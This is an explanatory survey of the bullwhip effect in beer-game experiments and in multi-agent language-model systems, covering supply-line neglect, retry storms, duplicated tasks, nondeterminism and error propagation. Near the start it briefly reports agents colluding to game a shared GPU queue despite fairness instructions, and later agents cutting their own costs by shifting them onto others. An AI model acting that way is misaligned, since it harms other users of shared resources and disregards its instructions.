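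No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents ask for more computing capacity, requests or tokens than they need because they expect rationing. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its "competitive resource overreach" scenario, agents that share a server request too much computing capacity and cause congestion. But requests can exceed capacity even if every agent is honest, just as two shops that each need 60 units will together order more than the 100 available. To detect exaggeration, the experimenters would have to compare each request with what the agent needed.

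In another of their scenarios, agents compete for cheap time on a graphics processor and can pay a fee to secure a place in the queue. Some pairs of agents moved each other forward and delayed the rest. They gamed the queue without overstating how much time they needed. Telling agents to be fair often failed to prevent such behaviour.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a game that divides a fixed resource among agents in proportion to their bids. Agents pay what they bid, so asking for more always costs them something. The game therefore lacks the cheap surplus orders that drive shortage gaming.

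Agents can overload a shared service even when none of them asks for more than it needs. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which 11 agents shared one Anthropic account key and one network connection. Three failed with connection or server errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens, while the other eight finished because they happened to spread out their requests. A rule that rewards honest requests would not have prevented these failures, because too many requests arriving at once caused them. Agents that repeat a request after a timeout can add to such a load.

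## Forgetting what has already been ordered

An agent that repeats a request because the answer is late acts like many beer game players, who order more when their stock is low. A week later the stock is still low because the beer is on its way, so they order the same beer again. Sterman compares them to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes and stops only when the first one arrives. This kind of over-ordering can happen without forecasts, fixed costs or expected shortages.

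### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman assumed that players can't work out the best order in the time they have. Instead, they start from the demand they expect and adjust it:

order = expected demand + a × (desired stock − stock) + b × (desired supply line − supply line)

Backlog counts as negative stock, and an order can't be negative. The number a is the share of the stock gap that the player tries to close each week, and b/a is the share of the supply line that the player counts. If a and b are both 1, the rule is the order-up-to policy. If b is 0, the player forgets every order until it arrives.

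Suppose a shop sells four cases a week, wants 12 in stock, and waits three weeks for a delivery. In week 1 customers buy 12 cases, which leaves the stock eight short. The shop still expects to sell four a week and tries to close the whole gap at once:

| Week | Customers buy | Order, all of supply line counted | Order, a third counted | Order, none counted | Stock, none counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
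| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 20 |

The shop that counts its whole supply line orders the eight missing cases once, while the shop that counts none of it orders them three times. The second shop ends up with 28 cases and then orders nothing for six weeks. By week 13 its stock is down to four cases again and the cycle restarts, even though customers have bought four cases every week since week 2.

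Sterman fitted the rule to the orders of 44 players in 11 teams. On average, it explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders. The average player closed about a quarter of the stock gap each week and counted 34% of the supply line. Only five players counted more than two thirds. In simulations, the version of the rule with the lowest costs counted the whole supply line and closed the whole gap every week. The real teams' costs were ten times as high.

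The factory in a team called Grizzly tried to close 65% of the gap in its stock each week. It ignored the orders already in its three-week supply line, so it ordered almost twice what it was missing before the first delivery came. Its distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, while the factory's own rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases. The limit given earlier for corrections with a three-week delay is 62%, so at 65% the factory was reacting just strongly enough for its swings to keep growing.

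The Suds team's factory had a harder task, because its distributor's orders climbed to 50. But it counted its whole supply line and closed 35% of the gap each week, and its orders rose only 85% as much as the distributor's. That is a gain of 0.85, compared with 2.9 for Grizzly's factory.

Players rarely recognise what they have done. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that peaked somewhere between 12 and 40 cases. Many thought better forecasts of customer demand would have helped. A perfect forecast would not have helped the shop in the table, which already expected the right demand from week 2.

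Sterman suspects that the forgetting happens at the level of the market, and does not believe that managers in real companies simply forget their own orders. Each property developer, for example, knows about its own unfinished office buildings but not everyone else's, so together they can fill the same shortage several times over.

### The same game with known demand

Sterman's players didn't know how demand would develop, so some of their large orders may have been reasonable guesses. Croson and Donohue (2006) removed this explanation in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*. The beer game already leaves out batching, rationing and price changes, which left forecast updating as the only operational cause. To make forecasting unnecessary, they told all players that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each period, with every number equally likely, and kept this written on the board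 throughout the game. The best policy is then to order exactly what one's own customer has ordered.

Eleven teams of business students played for 48 periods. In 27 of the 33 pairs of neighbouring stages, or 82%, the supplier's orders varied more than its customer's. The average variance of orders grew 5.4-fold from retailer to factory, compared with 5.5-fold in Sterman's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two games had different demand patterns, but it gives no sign that knowing the demand distribution did much to reduce the amplification.

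Croson and Donohue then estimated how each player's orders responded to stock and to the supply line. The average player ordered 0.24 more cases for each case missing from stock, but only 0.03 fewer for each case already on order. By this measure, the players counted about 13% of the supply line, even less than Sterman's players had, and all 44 gave it less weight than stock. Some discount is reasonable because a supplier that has run out will deliver late, but that hardly justifies a discount of 87%.

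Croson and Donohue repeated the game with five teams of logistics professionals, who also gave too little weight to the supply line despite their experience. Variance grew in 75% of their pairs, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These players received no payment, and many already knew the game.

### Language models as players

Jiang and colleagues gave the same four roles to language models. They compared two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each kind of team played 32 games of 20 periods. Customer demand had a variance of about 6.7, which gives the ratios in the third column:

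| All four agents | Median variance of orders | Ratio to customer demand | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 2.8 | 751 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 487 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 3.5 | 642 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 567 |

For two groups of people in a replication of the human experiment, the medians were 20.5 and 30.9. The reasoning models were therefore steadier than people, and the ordinary models were roughly as steady as people. Order variance still grew along the chain with every model, and every kind of team gave the supply line less weight than stock. Jiang and colleagues report that this difference in weight is statistically significant but not how large it is, so their agents may have counted 10% of the supply line or 80%.

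Better reasoning helped when all four agents had it. But when a single reasoning model joined three ordinary ones as wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own costs fell while the variance of orders and the total cost of the chain rose. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to neglect of the supply line and argue that a more capable agent overreacts more strongly to misleading orders. The instructions probably contributed, because they told each agent to minimise its own cost, which it could do by pushing costs onto the others.

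Imitation of the people whose writing they learned from can't fully explain why language models give the supply line too little weight. Jiang and colleagues also trained two reinforcement-learning programs, which learned the game by trial and error, without human text. Both amplified demand and gave the supply line too little weight. A simple formula that set its stock target from recent demand did neither to a significant degree.

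Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found a bullwhip effect in all five models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Their highest figure, 28.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is a ratio of standard deviations between neighbouring stages, equal to a variance ratio of more than 800. This ratio can be very large when the customer's orders hardly vary, so it doesn't necessarily mean the supplier's orders were huge.

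The same Gemini model was the only one of the five whose orders didn't drift towards average demand in a simpler problem, where an agent orders stock for a single day. Its skill at single orders evidently didn't carry over to a chain with delays. Zhao and colleagues attribute the amplification to agents overestimating demand, but they didn't measure how much of the stock already on order the agents took into account.

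In a third study, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had 11 models take the place of people in nine management experiments. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced Croson and Donohue's finding that orders fluctuate less when players can see one another's stock. The nine models that failed to reproduce it may still have produced a bullwhip effect, so their results don't contradict the other two studies. Zhang and colleagues also required a p-value below 0.01, which the original result, at 0.028, would not have met.

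### Agents that count most of their supply line

The typhoon experiment gives the best estimates for recent models. Joo and colleagues used the same known demand and delays as Croson and Donohue, and estimated for each company how its orders responded to stock and to the supply line. They also took account of the agent's previous order, so that an agent which just orders smoothly doesn't appear to be counting its supply line. The ranges cover the four companies in each chain:

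| Player | Share of stock gap closed per period | Share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13% to 28% | 69% to 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 14% to 25% | 47% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% to 25% | 52% to 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6% to 8% | 27% at most |
| Sterman's players, average | 26% | 34% |
| Croson and Donohue's players, average | 24% | 13% |

Terra, Sol and Opus closed stock gaps about as fast as people did, or somewhat more slowly, but they counted much more of what they had already ordered than people did. Sonnet's importer counted 27% of what it had on order, and its wholesaler counted 13%. Its retailer and factory tended to order more when more was on the way. The estimates use all days, including those with warnings and closures, so they may not describe ordinary days exactly.

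Orders in all four chains varied less than customer demand in normal weather, although the supply chain could produce a bullwhip effect. When Joo and colleagues ran it with Sterman's rule and his average estimates for people, the bullwhip ratio relative to customer demand rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 1.32 and 2.48 at the next two stages and 3.76 at the factory.

Sonnet ignored most of its supply line and still ordered smoothly because it reacted so weakly to low stock. If an agent is eight cases short and closes 7% of the gap each day, it orders about half a case extra that day. Even if it forgets these extra orders for the four days until the first delivery, it has ordered only about two extra cases and can't overshoot. Grizzly's factory would have ordered almost 16 extra cases in that time. Neglecting the supply line does harm only when an agent also reacts strongly to low stock, and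 an agent that ordered four cases every day regardless would have no bullwhip effect.

Chains with smooth orders could still be expensive. In normal weather, the Terra chain cost 4% more than a chain with the order-up-to policy, Sol 16%, Opus 44% and Sonnet 77%. Opus and Sonnet held a lot of unnecessary stock. Sonnet's ordering habits became expensive once the typhoon warnings arrived. Its importer ordered 2.2 more units a day while the port was closed, although none of those units could arrive before the port reopened.

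### Why some agents amplify and others don't

The most obvious difference between these experiments is the models. Joo and colleagues tested models from late 2026, while the other beer games used models from 2025 or earlier. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, teams of reasoning models also placed steadier orders than teams of non-reasoning models. But newer models don't always order steadily. In MANGO Arena, retailers running on GPT-6 Luna had orders 12.7 times as variable as customer demand, even without a disruption.

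The agents' knowledge of demand may matter more. The prompt in the typhoon experiment included the demand distribution every day. Jiang and colleagues also describe demand as known, but the prompts printed in their paper never mention the distribution. If their agents had to infer demand from incoming orders, forecast updating again contributed to the amplification, and neglect of the supply line may account for only part of it.

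The typhoon prompt also listed, next to stock and backlog, the number of units "ordered, not yet received", followed by the agent's complete record of past orders. An agent could hardly forget an order and only had to subtract it. It also had instructions to minimise the cost of the whole chain, whereas the agents of Jiang and colleagues managed their own costs.

The length of the game could contribute too. Both experiments started every company with 12 units in stock and more on the way. After the first order, the retailer, the wholesaler and the importer each had 28 units in stock or on the way, while the cheapest target in normal weather was 20. A sensible agent therefore orders less at the start, and its supplier takes this for a fall in demand. This one-off adjustment accounts for a larger share of the variance in a game of 20 periods than in one of 40.

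No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. Joo and colleagues suggest a simple test in which the prompt shows each agent the sum of its stock and supply line, minus backlog. If Sonnet then behaved more like Terra, its problem would be arithmetic or attention; otherwise, it would be how Sonnet decides.

### Sending a request again

Software can double order too. When a program sends a request and gets no answer within a set time, it usually sends the request again. This is often the right thing to do, because the sender can't tell whether the first request was lost or is just slow. In the beer game, by contrast, beer on order may be late but is never lost.

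Retries multiply when several layers retry failed requests. Suppose a coordinating agent gives a task to a research agent, which calls a search tool, which calls a web service, which queries a database. Each of the four callers makes up to three attempts before it reports failure. If the database is down, the service queries it three times. The search tool then calls the service twice more, which brings the total to nine queries. The research agent's retries raise the total to 27, and the coordinating agent's raise it to 81. Each layer made only three attempts per request, but had no information about the other layers' retries.

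How much this matters depends on why the requests fail. If each query fails with probability f, independently of the others, the average number of queries for one task is (1 − f⁸¹)/(1 − f):

| Share of queries that fail | Average queries per task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 56 |
| 100% | 81 |

Retrying takes little extra work and protects against random failures, even frequent ones. It becomes dangerous when requests all fail for the same reason, especially overload. Engineers call the resulting flood of repeated requests a retry storm.

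A retry storm can outlast its cause. Suppose a service can process 100 requests a second but receives only 60 new ones. Then it stalls for a minute. Requests pile up, and each waits so long that its sender gives up and tries again, making up to three attempts in all. When the service restarts, it receives 180 requests a second. It handles them in order, and by the time it answers one, the sender has stopped waiting. The queue keeps growing even though the service is running at full speed again.

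This is a metastable failure, meaning that the system has a healthy state and a failed state, each of which sustains itself under the same demand. In the example, the service recovers by itself only if new requests fall below 33 a second, because it can then handle three attempts at each. Otherwise someone has to clear the queue or stop the retries. The beer game has no exact counterpart, because players who double-order eventually receive the beer and stop, whereas a sender that has given up on a request gains nothing from the late answer.

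### Doing the same task twice

AI agents add another layer of retries, because an agent that reads an error message can try again after the software's automatic attempts have failed. Agents can also repeat whole subtasks. A coordinator that has assigned a long search and received no reply may assign it to a second agent while the first is still working. The coordinator's supply line consists of the tasks it has handed out, and it can account for them only if they appear in its context. If software shortens a long context by summarising it and the summary leaves out a pending task, the coordinator has literally forgotten that task. Sterman found it hard to believe that managers forgot in this way.

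Agents without a coordinator can duplicate work even if each remembers everything it has started. This is how the redundant fixes in the S-Bus experiment arose. Like the property developers, the agents all saw the same gap, and none accounted for the work others had already begun to fill it.

The harm a duplicate does depends on the task. Two agents that look up the same fact waste some tokens, though the second answer may serve as a check on the first, whereas two agents that pay the same invoice spend the money twice. Payment services commonly guard against this by letting the sender attach an identifier to a request, so that a repeat with the same identifier has no further effect. This works for automatic retries, which send an exact copy, but fails if an agent starts the task again and creates a new identifier, because the service then cannot recognise the second payment as a repeat.

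## Variation that the agents create themselves

An agent that fails to account for part of its supply line does so consistently, and would make much the same error in the next game. But the same language model can also make different decisions in exactly the same situation. Lee and colleagues' four causes of the bullwhip effect don't include this source of variation.

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Even then, identical requests can produce different answers, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Providers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore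 how it rounds the results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can decide between them. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When it made the calculation independent of the other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Agent bullwhip

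Long and colleagues studied how such differences spread through a supply chain. They ran the same beer game many times and calculated, for each stage and week, the variance of the order across runs. Their ratio for neighbouring stages is

run-to-run variance of a stage's order in week t / run-to-run variance of its customer's order in week t

If the wholesaler's order in week 15 has a variance of 4 across runs and the distributor's has a variance of 12, the distributor's ratio is 3. The retailer has no ratio, because its customers buy the same amount in every run. Long and colleagues call a ratio above 1 agent bullwhip. They also use the term when the variance of one stage's orders across runs rises from one week to the next.

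The ordinary bullwhip ratio is based on variation between weeks within a run, so it can be high when run-to-run variance is low, and vice versa. A factory that orders four cases every week in one run and twelve every week in the next has run-to-run variance, but its orders don't vary within either run. A scripted order-up-to policy can have a large bullwhip ratio and no run-to-run variance.

In the main experiment, each model played 30 games of 25 weeks, with the usual jump in customer demand from four cases to eight. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average:

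| Model | Average total cost | Standard deviation | Highest cost | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 2,103 | 8,912 | 52% |

People varied even more. Six student teams that played 25 weeks had costs between 1,583 and 14,755, with a coefficient of variation of about 90%, even after Long and colleagues excluded a seventh team with a cost of 79,879. But each team played only once, so the spread includes differences in skill between teams, whereas each model's 30 games had the same player, instructions and customers.

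Long and colleagues plotted the orders of the Qwen chain, the steadiest of the three. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. These differences also grew over the weeks.

The researchers then held customer demand at four cases for the whole game, and the same pattern appeared, so the agents don't need a jump in demand to produce it. They present this test as isolating the agents' decisions, but the first experiment had already done that, since all 30 runs had the same demand.

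### Separating the agents' variation from the customers'

In real use, customers and agents both vary. The law of total variance splits the variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance of the average order across demand records + average run-to-run variance within a demand record

Long and colleagues call the first part demand-driven and the second decision-driven. Growth of the second part from stage to stage is the decision bullwhip. Suppose a wholesaler faces two equally likely demand records, one calm and one busy, and plays each of them twice:

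| Demand | Order in first run | Order in second run | Average | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Busy | 8 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

The averages of 4 and 10 have a variance of 9, and the variance between runs averages 2.5. The two add up to 11.5, which is also the variance of all four orders together. About a fifth of that total comes from the wholesaler's own inconsistency.

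Measuring both parts requires several demand records and several runs of each. Long and colleagues used many runs but one demand record at a time, so they measured only the second part. In the typhoon experiment, Joo and colleagues used ten demand records but drew each decision only once, and they note that their results cannot separate the two parts. Their software reused an agent's earlier answer whenever the agent received an identical prompt, so the chains with and without a typhoon warning were identical until the warning arrived. Chance could still make them differ afterwards. The second part can be large, judging by Amar's reruns, in which a bullwhip ratio changed 17-fold on the same customer demand.

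### A model of how differences grow

Long and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the decision bullwhip. Every stage forecasts demand with exponential smoothing, giving the newest figure a weight of λ. It then follows an order-up-to policy with a target that covers θ weeks of forecast demand. Each week, a random shock with mean zero and variance σ² shifts the target. The shocks are independent of one another and of demand. The lead time is fixed, and orders may be negative.

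Suppose a shock raises the retailer's target by three cases this week. The retailer orders three extra cases, and next week, when the target is back to normal, it orders three fewer. Its order is therefore

order = response to incoming orders + this week's shock − last week's shock

The two shocks are independent, so together they add 2σ² to the variance of the stage's orders. The next stage then treats this variation as if it were demand and multiplies it by at least

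Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

This is the ordinary bullwhip ratio for exponential smoothing. For the retailer that Dejonckheere and colleagues used as their main example, with θ = 5 and λ = 1/9, it is 2.44. The decision-driven variance at stage k is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1))

With σ² = 1, the model gives these variances for that forecast and for one that hardly reacts to new data:

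| Stage | λ = 1/9 (at least) | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.0 | 2 |
| Wholesaler | 6.9 | 4 |
| Distributor | 18.8 | 6 |
| Factory | 47.7 | 8 |

In the right-hand column, every stage passes on the variation it receives at its original size and adds some of its own. Yet the ratios between neighbouring stages are 2, 1.5 and 1.33, which all count as agent bullwhip under the definition. The measure therefore has the same weakness as the ordinary bullwhip ratio. The plots of the Qwen chain would look broadly similar in either case.

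In the model by Long and colleagues, a smoother forecast reduces both the demand-driven and the decision-driven parts of the variance, because the same factor Γ multiplies both. This casts doubt on their claim that classic remedies such as smoothing demand mainly reduce the demand-driven part. In the table, a smoother forecast lowers the factory's decision-driven variance from at least 47.7 to 8 without making any agent more consistent. Smoothing can't remove the new variation that each stage adds.

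The model doesn't fully explain the growth over time either. In the model, run-to-run variance never falls from one week to the next, but it levels off early. The retailer's variance reaches its final level in the second week, and with θ = 5 and λ = 1/9, even the factory's is close to its final level by the fifth. In the experiment, the spread kept widening well after the fifth week.

The model leaves out two things that could keep differences growing. Its stages account for their whole supply line, whereas Long and colleagues observed agents neglecting theirs. It also allows negative orders, but in the beer game neither orders nor stock can fall below zero. *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model* (Mosekilde and Laugesen) attributes the game's nonlinear behaviour to these limits.

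With such limits, a chain with fixed decision rules can become chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model* reports chaos in simulations with realistic parameter values. In *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System*, Sterman (1988) fitted a decision rule to each of 49 people who had managed investment in a simulated economy, then simulated the rules without any randomness. About 40% of the rules produced repeating cycles or chaos instead of settling down. Only the chaotic rules would make small differences grow, and the investment game differs from the beer game. But these results show that a chain needs very little randomness to produce widely different runs.

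### Why majority votes did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order, first with 10 samples and then with 100. The spread between runs did not shrink, and taking the median instead gave similar results. They concluded that the instability comes from a poor ordering policy rather than incidental randomness, because a model without a sound method for controlling stock repeats the same faulty reasoning in every sample.

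But a poor policy can't make runs differ by itself, because a player who always orders far too much does so in every run. If the votes had removed all the randomness, the 30 runs would have been identical, however badly the agents played. They were not identical, so the votes must have come out differently from run to run.

This is quite likely if an agent's answers are closely divided. Suppose they are split between ordering 8 cases and ordering 12, and the software breaks ties at random:

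| Single answers that say 12 | Votes of 10 that choose 12 | Votes of 100 that choose 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 45% | 38% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If an agent choosing between two orders picks one of them 45% of the time, taking a majority vote over a hundred samples reduces the variance of its order by less than half. Four agents make 100 decisions over 25 weeks, so even a few closely divided votes can make runs diverge. If each vote has a 1% chance of going the other way, 63% of runs contain at least one unusual order, and stock and backlogs differ from then on.

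The failure of the median is more surprising, because if an agent's answers followed a bell curve, the median of 100 samples would have only about 1.6% of the variance of a single answer, or about an eighth of the standard deviation. Either the answers cluster around different orders, or the chain makes the remaining differences grow quickly. If differences doubled every two weeks, for example, they would grow from an eighth of their original size back to full size in only six weeks.

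So the policy matters because it determines how divided the answers are and how fast differences grow, but randomness has to create those differences first. Long and colleagues make a similar point about their model when they explain that voting fails unless it brings the decision variance very close to zero. Training the Qwen model on the game made its runs much more alike, which also fits both explanations, since training could make the answers less divided and also make the policy react less strongly.

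A direct test would run the Qwen model with deterministic calculations, so that all runs were identical. The experimenters could then change one order by one case and measure how much the later orders changed. That would isolate the growth due to the policy alone.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) found similar limits outside supply chains. They ran ten reasoning strategies and twelve models 30 times each on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and more reasoning effort didn't make them steadier. Voting over several chains of reasoning had the highest run-to-run noise of the ten strategies, 8.1 on a standardised scale, compared with 2.7 for a single chain.

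These results rule out the temperature setting as the main cause, but not randomness in general. Potatmitis and colleagues list the way the provider's servers batch requests as one of the remaining possible causes. In one test, they replaced the component that scored intermediate steps in a number puzzle with one that was always right, and the final scores varied less. Scoring errors had evidently been spreading into later steps.

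### Measuring it in pipelines that pass text

The ratio can't be computed directly for text, because text has no variance. The variance of a number is half the average squared difference between two independent runs, so one could replace that difference with a measure of how much two texts differ. The result would depend heavily on what counts as a difference.

Suppose the city runs its bus pipeline many times, and the researcher records 52 million trips instead of 42 million in one run out of ten. The other agents add no errors of their own:

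| What is compared between runs | Researcher's notes | Final report | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 100% of pairs differ | 100% of pairs differ | 1 |
| Whether the figure is right | 18% of pairs differ | 18% of pairs differ | 1 |
| Size of the figure, in millions | variance 9 | variance 49.7 | 5.5 |

Exact wording is useless for this comparison, because two runs almost never produce the same sentences and the ratio can't rise once every pair differs. Marking answers right or wrong makes them easy to compare, but doesn't show whether the error has grown. The size of the ridership figure does show this, and the ratio of 5.5 is the square of the analyst's gain of 2.35. This method works only because the notes and the report both contain a ridership figure. A researcher's list of sources and a writer's recommendation can't be compared this way, because they share no common measure.

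*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the sequence of tools agents use separately from the inputs they give those tools. Two agents may both search and then calculate, but search for different things. Different sequences can also lead to the same answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents the same questions repeatedly and counted 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions with at most two sequences and 41% to 65% on those with four or more. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that consistency doesn't prove correctness, because an agent can fail in the same way every time.

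In some pipelines, variation travels from an earlier agent to the final result. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a chain of agents suggested diagnoses for 624 patients with rare diseases. The experimenters reran the chain, each time removing one agent that came after the diagnostician. These later agents could not affect the diagnostician's ranking, so the share of patients whose correct disease ranked first should have stayed the same. It changed by up to 2.4 percentage points because the diagnostician gave new answers in each run, and someone who took the largest change at face value would have wrongly attributed it to the removed agent.

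It is less clear whether longer chains vary more. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) tested ways of finding personal information in medical records. The accuracy score, which ranges from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs for a two-agent pipeline and 0.002 for a single agent. But the pipeline and the single agent used different Claude models, and the pipeline's model didn't let users set the temperature. The pipeline's best runs scored higher than every single-agent run.

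*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite, with a standard deviation of 0.003 for a chain of two models and 0.032 for one of them alone. This comparison is no fairer, because the single model answered 181 difficult questions and the chain answered 500 ordinary ones. An average over 500 questions can also stay steady while many individual answers change.

In *ARIA* (2026), an agent tested car entertainment systems, running each of six tasks five times. Tasks of one to three steps gave the same result every time, while those with more than seven steps were less stable. Most of the instability came from runs that stopped with an error, not from runs that reached opposite verdicts.

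None of these figures is a ratio between neighbouring agents, and even such a ratio would mix inherited and fresh variation. Experimenters can separate the two with the law of total variance if they run an agent several times on each of several inputs. The variance of its average output across inputs is inherited, and the variance among its outputs for the same input is fresh. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured the fresh part for a model that judged other agents' work. When the judge scored the same recordings three times, the success rates of the two agents under test had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Complete reruns, with new recordings, gave 1.21 and 0.70 points. Three runs are too few to justify subtracting one set of figures from the other, but they suggest that much of the variation in the final score could come from the judge.

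## Factual errors passed from agent to agent

Anyone who relies on a pipeline's final report needs to know how consistent its agents are and what later agents do with an earlier agent's false statement. Those agents may repeat it, correct it, leave it out or build on it. The number of errors in the text, their size and how hard they are to find can therefore change in different directions, and most experiments measure only one of these.

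### Wrong figures in a financial pipeline

The pipeline in *The Hallucination Snowball* has the same four roles as the one for the bus report, but its sources are companies' official filings, which only the researcher sees. The writer produces a report of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks it only for consistency. The experimenters put 346 wrong figures into the researcher's output before the analyst read it, two or three for each of 140 questions. They raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

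Two detectors then checked each agent's output for these errors. GPT-4o, which did not have the correct figures, judged which claims looked suspicious. A simple program compared the numbers with the correct figures.

| Output of | GPT-4o found | Program found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
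| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline comes from the analyst and the writer, who turn figures into calculations and then into prose. The reviewer changes little.

These percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that had disappeared from the text by then, so part of the decline may only mean that fewer errors were left. But the two detectors together found 76.3% of the 346 in the final report, so at least that many remained, if the hits were genuine. GPT-4o found 50.9% of the 346, which is at most two thirds of the remaining errors, compared with 72.0% at the start. The remaining errors therefore did become harder for GPT-4o to find, by somewhere between 5 and 21 percentage points.

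The same problem affects the earlier estimate that the chance of an error going undetected rises from 24.6% to 89.3%. It comes from a version of the pipeline with a check at each handoff, and the 89.3% figure counts errors as undetected even if an earlier check had already removed them. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text when the last check ran, and that check missed a little over half of those.

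In another version, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, the experimenters measured what share of the wrong figures remained in each agent's output. The share fell from 96.8% in the researcher's output (the count missed a few figures because of their units) to 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the final report. More than a third of the errors disappeared, although no agent could check them against the filings. The writer dropped most of these, probably because a short report has no room for every figure. The paper predicts that more errors would survive in a pipeline of six agents, which is odd because the share fell at every handoff in its own experiment.

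Leaving a figure out doesn't undo what earlier agents concluded from it. In the paper's main example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives it as $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. This implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so they actually fell by 4%. The writer then blames the supposed rise on supply chain disruptions. If the writer had kept the growth rate but left out the $71.2 billion, checking only for the original wrong figure would have missed the error. The 60.7% therefore probably underestimates how many errors still affected the report. The experimenters didn't measure whether the errors got larger.

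Even a careful reader might not notice that a figure is 13% too high, because a large company's costs could plausibly be that high. The experimenters also asked four other models to find the errors in the researcher's output, where they should be easiest to spot. The best, a large Qwen3.5 model, found 87.0% of them, and a Llama 3 model found 51.4%. All four found wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts.

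### Errors that the models made themselves

In *Hallucination Cascade*, the models made the errors themselves. The agents answered questions on ten general topics, such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the question and all earlier answers before writing its own version. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. This gave each answer a score between 0 and 1, which is higher if the answer contains more unsupported claims.

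The average error score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in 250 chains of two agents, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in 250 chains of three. The paper's amplification factor, which is the last score divided by the first, was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. Both are below 1, so the errors shrank.

These factors are not clean measurements of gain, however. The average scores for each model match those for each position so exactly that GPT-5.3 must always have answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. If Llama simply makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would fall along the chain even if Llama ignored everything it had read. A further test of all six possible orders helps to separate the two effects. Each row covers two orders:

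| Last agent | Final score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 when it answered last (lower is better), so reading two other answers helped it. Having Llama answer last instead lowered the score by another 0.065. Roughly two fifths of the improvement in the three-agent chains therefore came from the choice of the last model.

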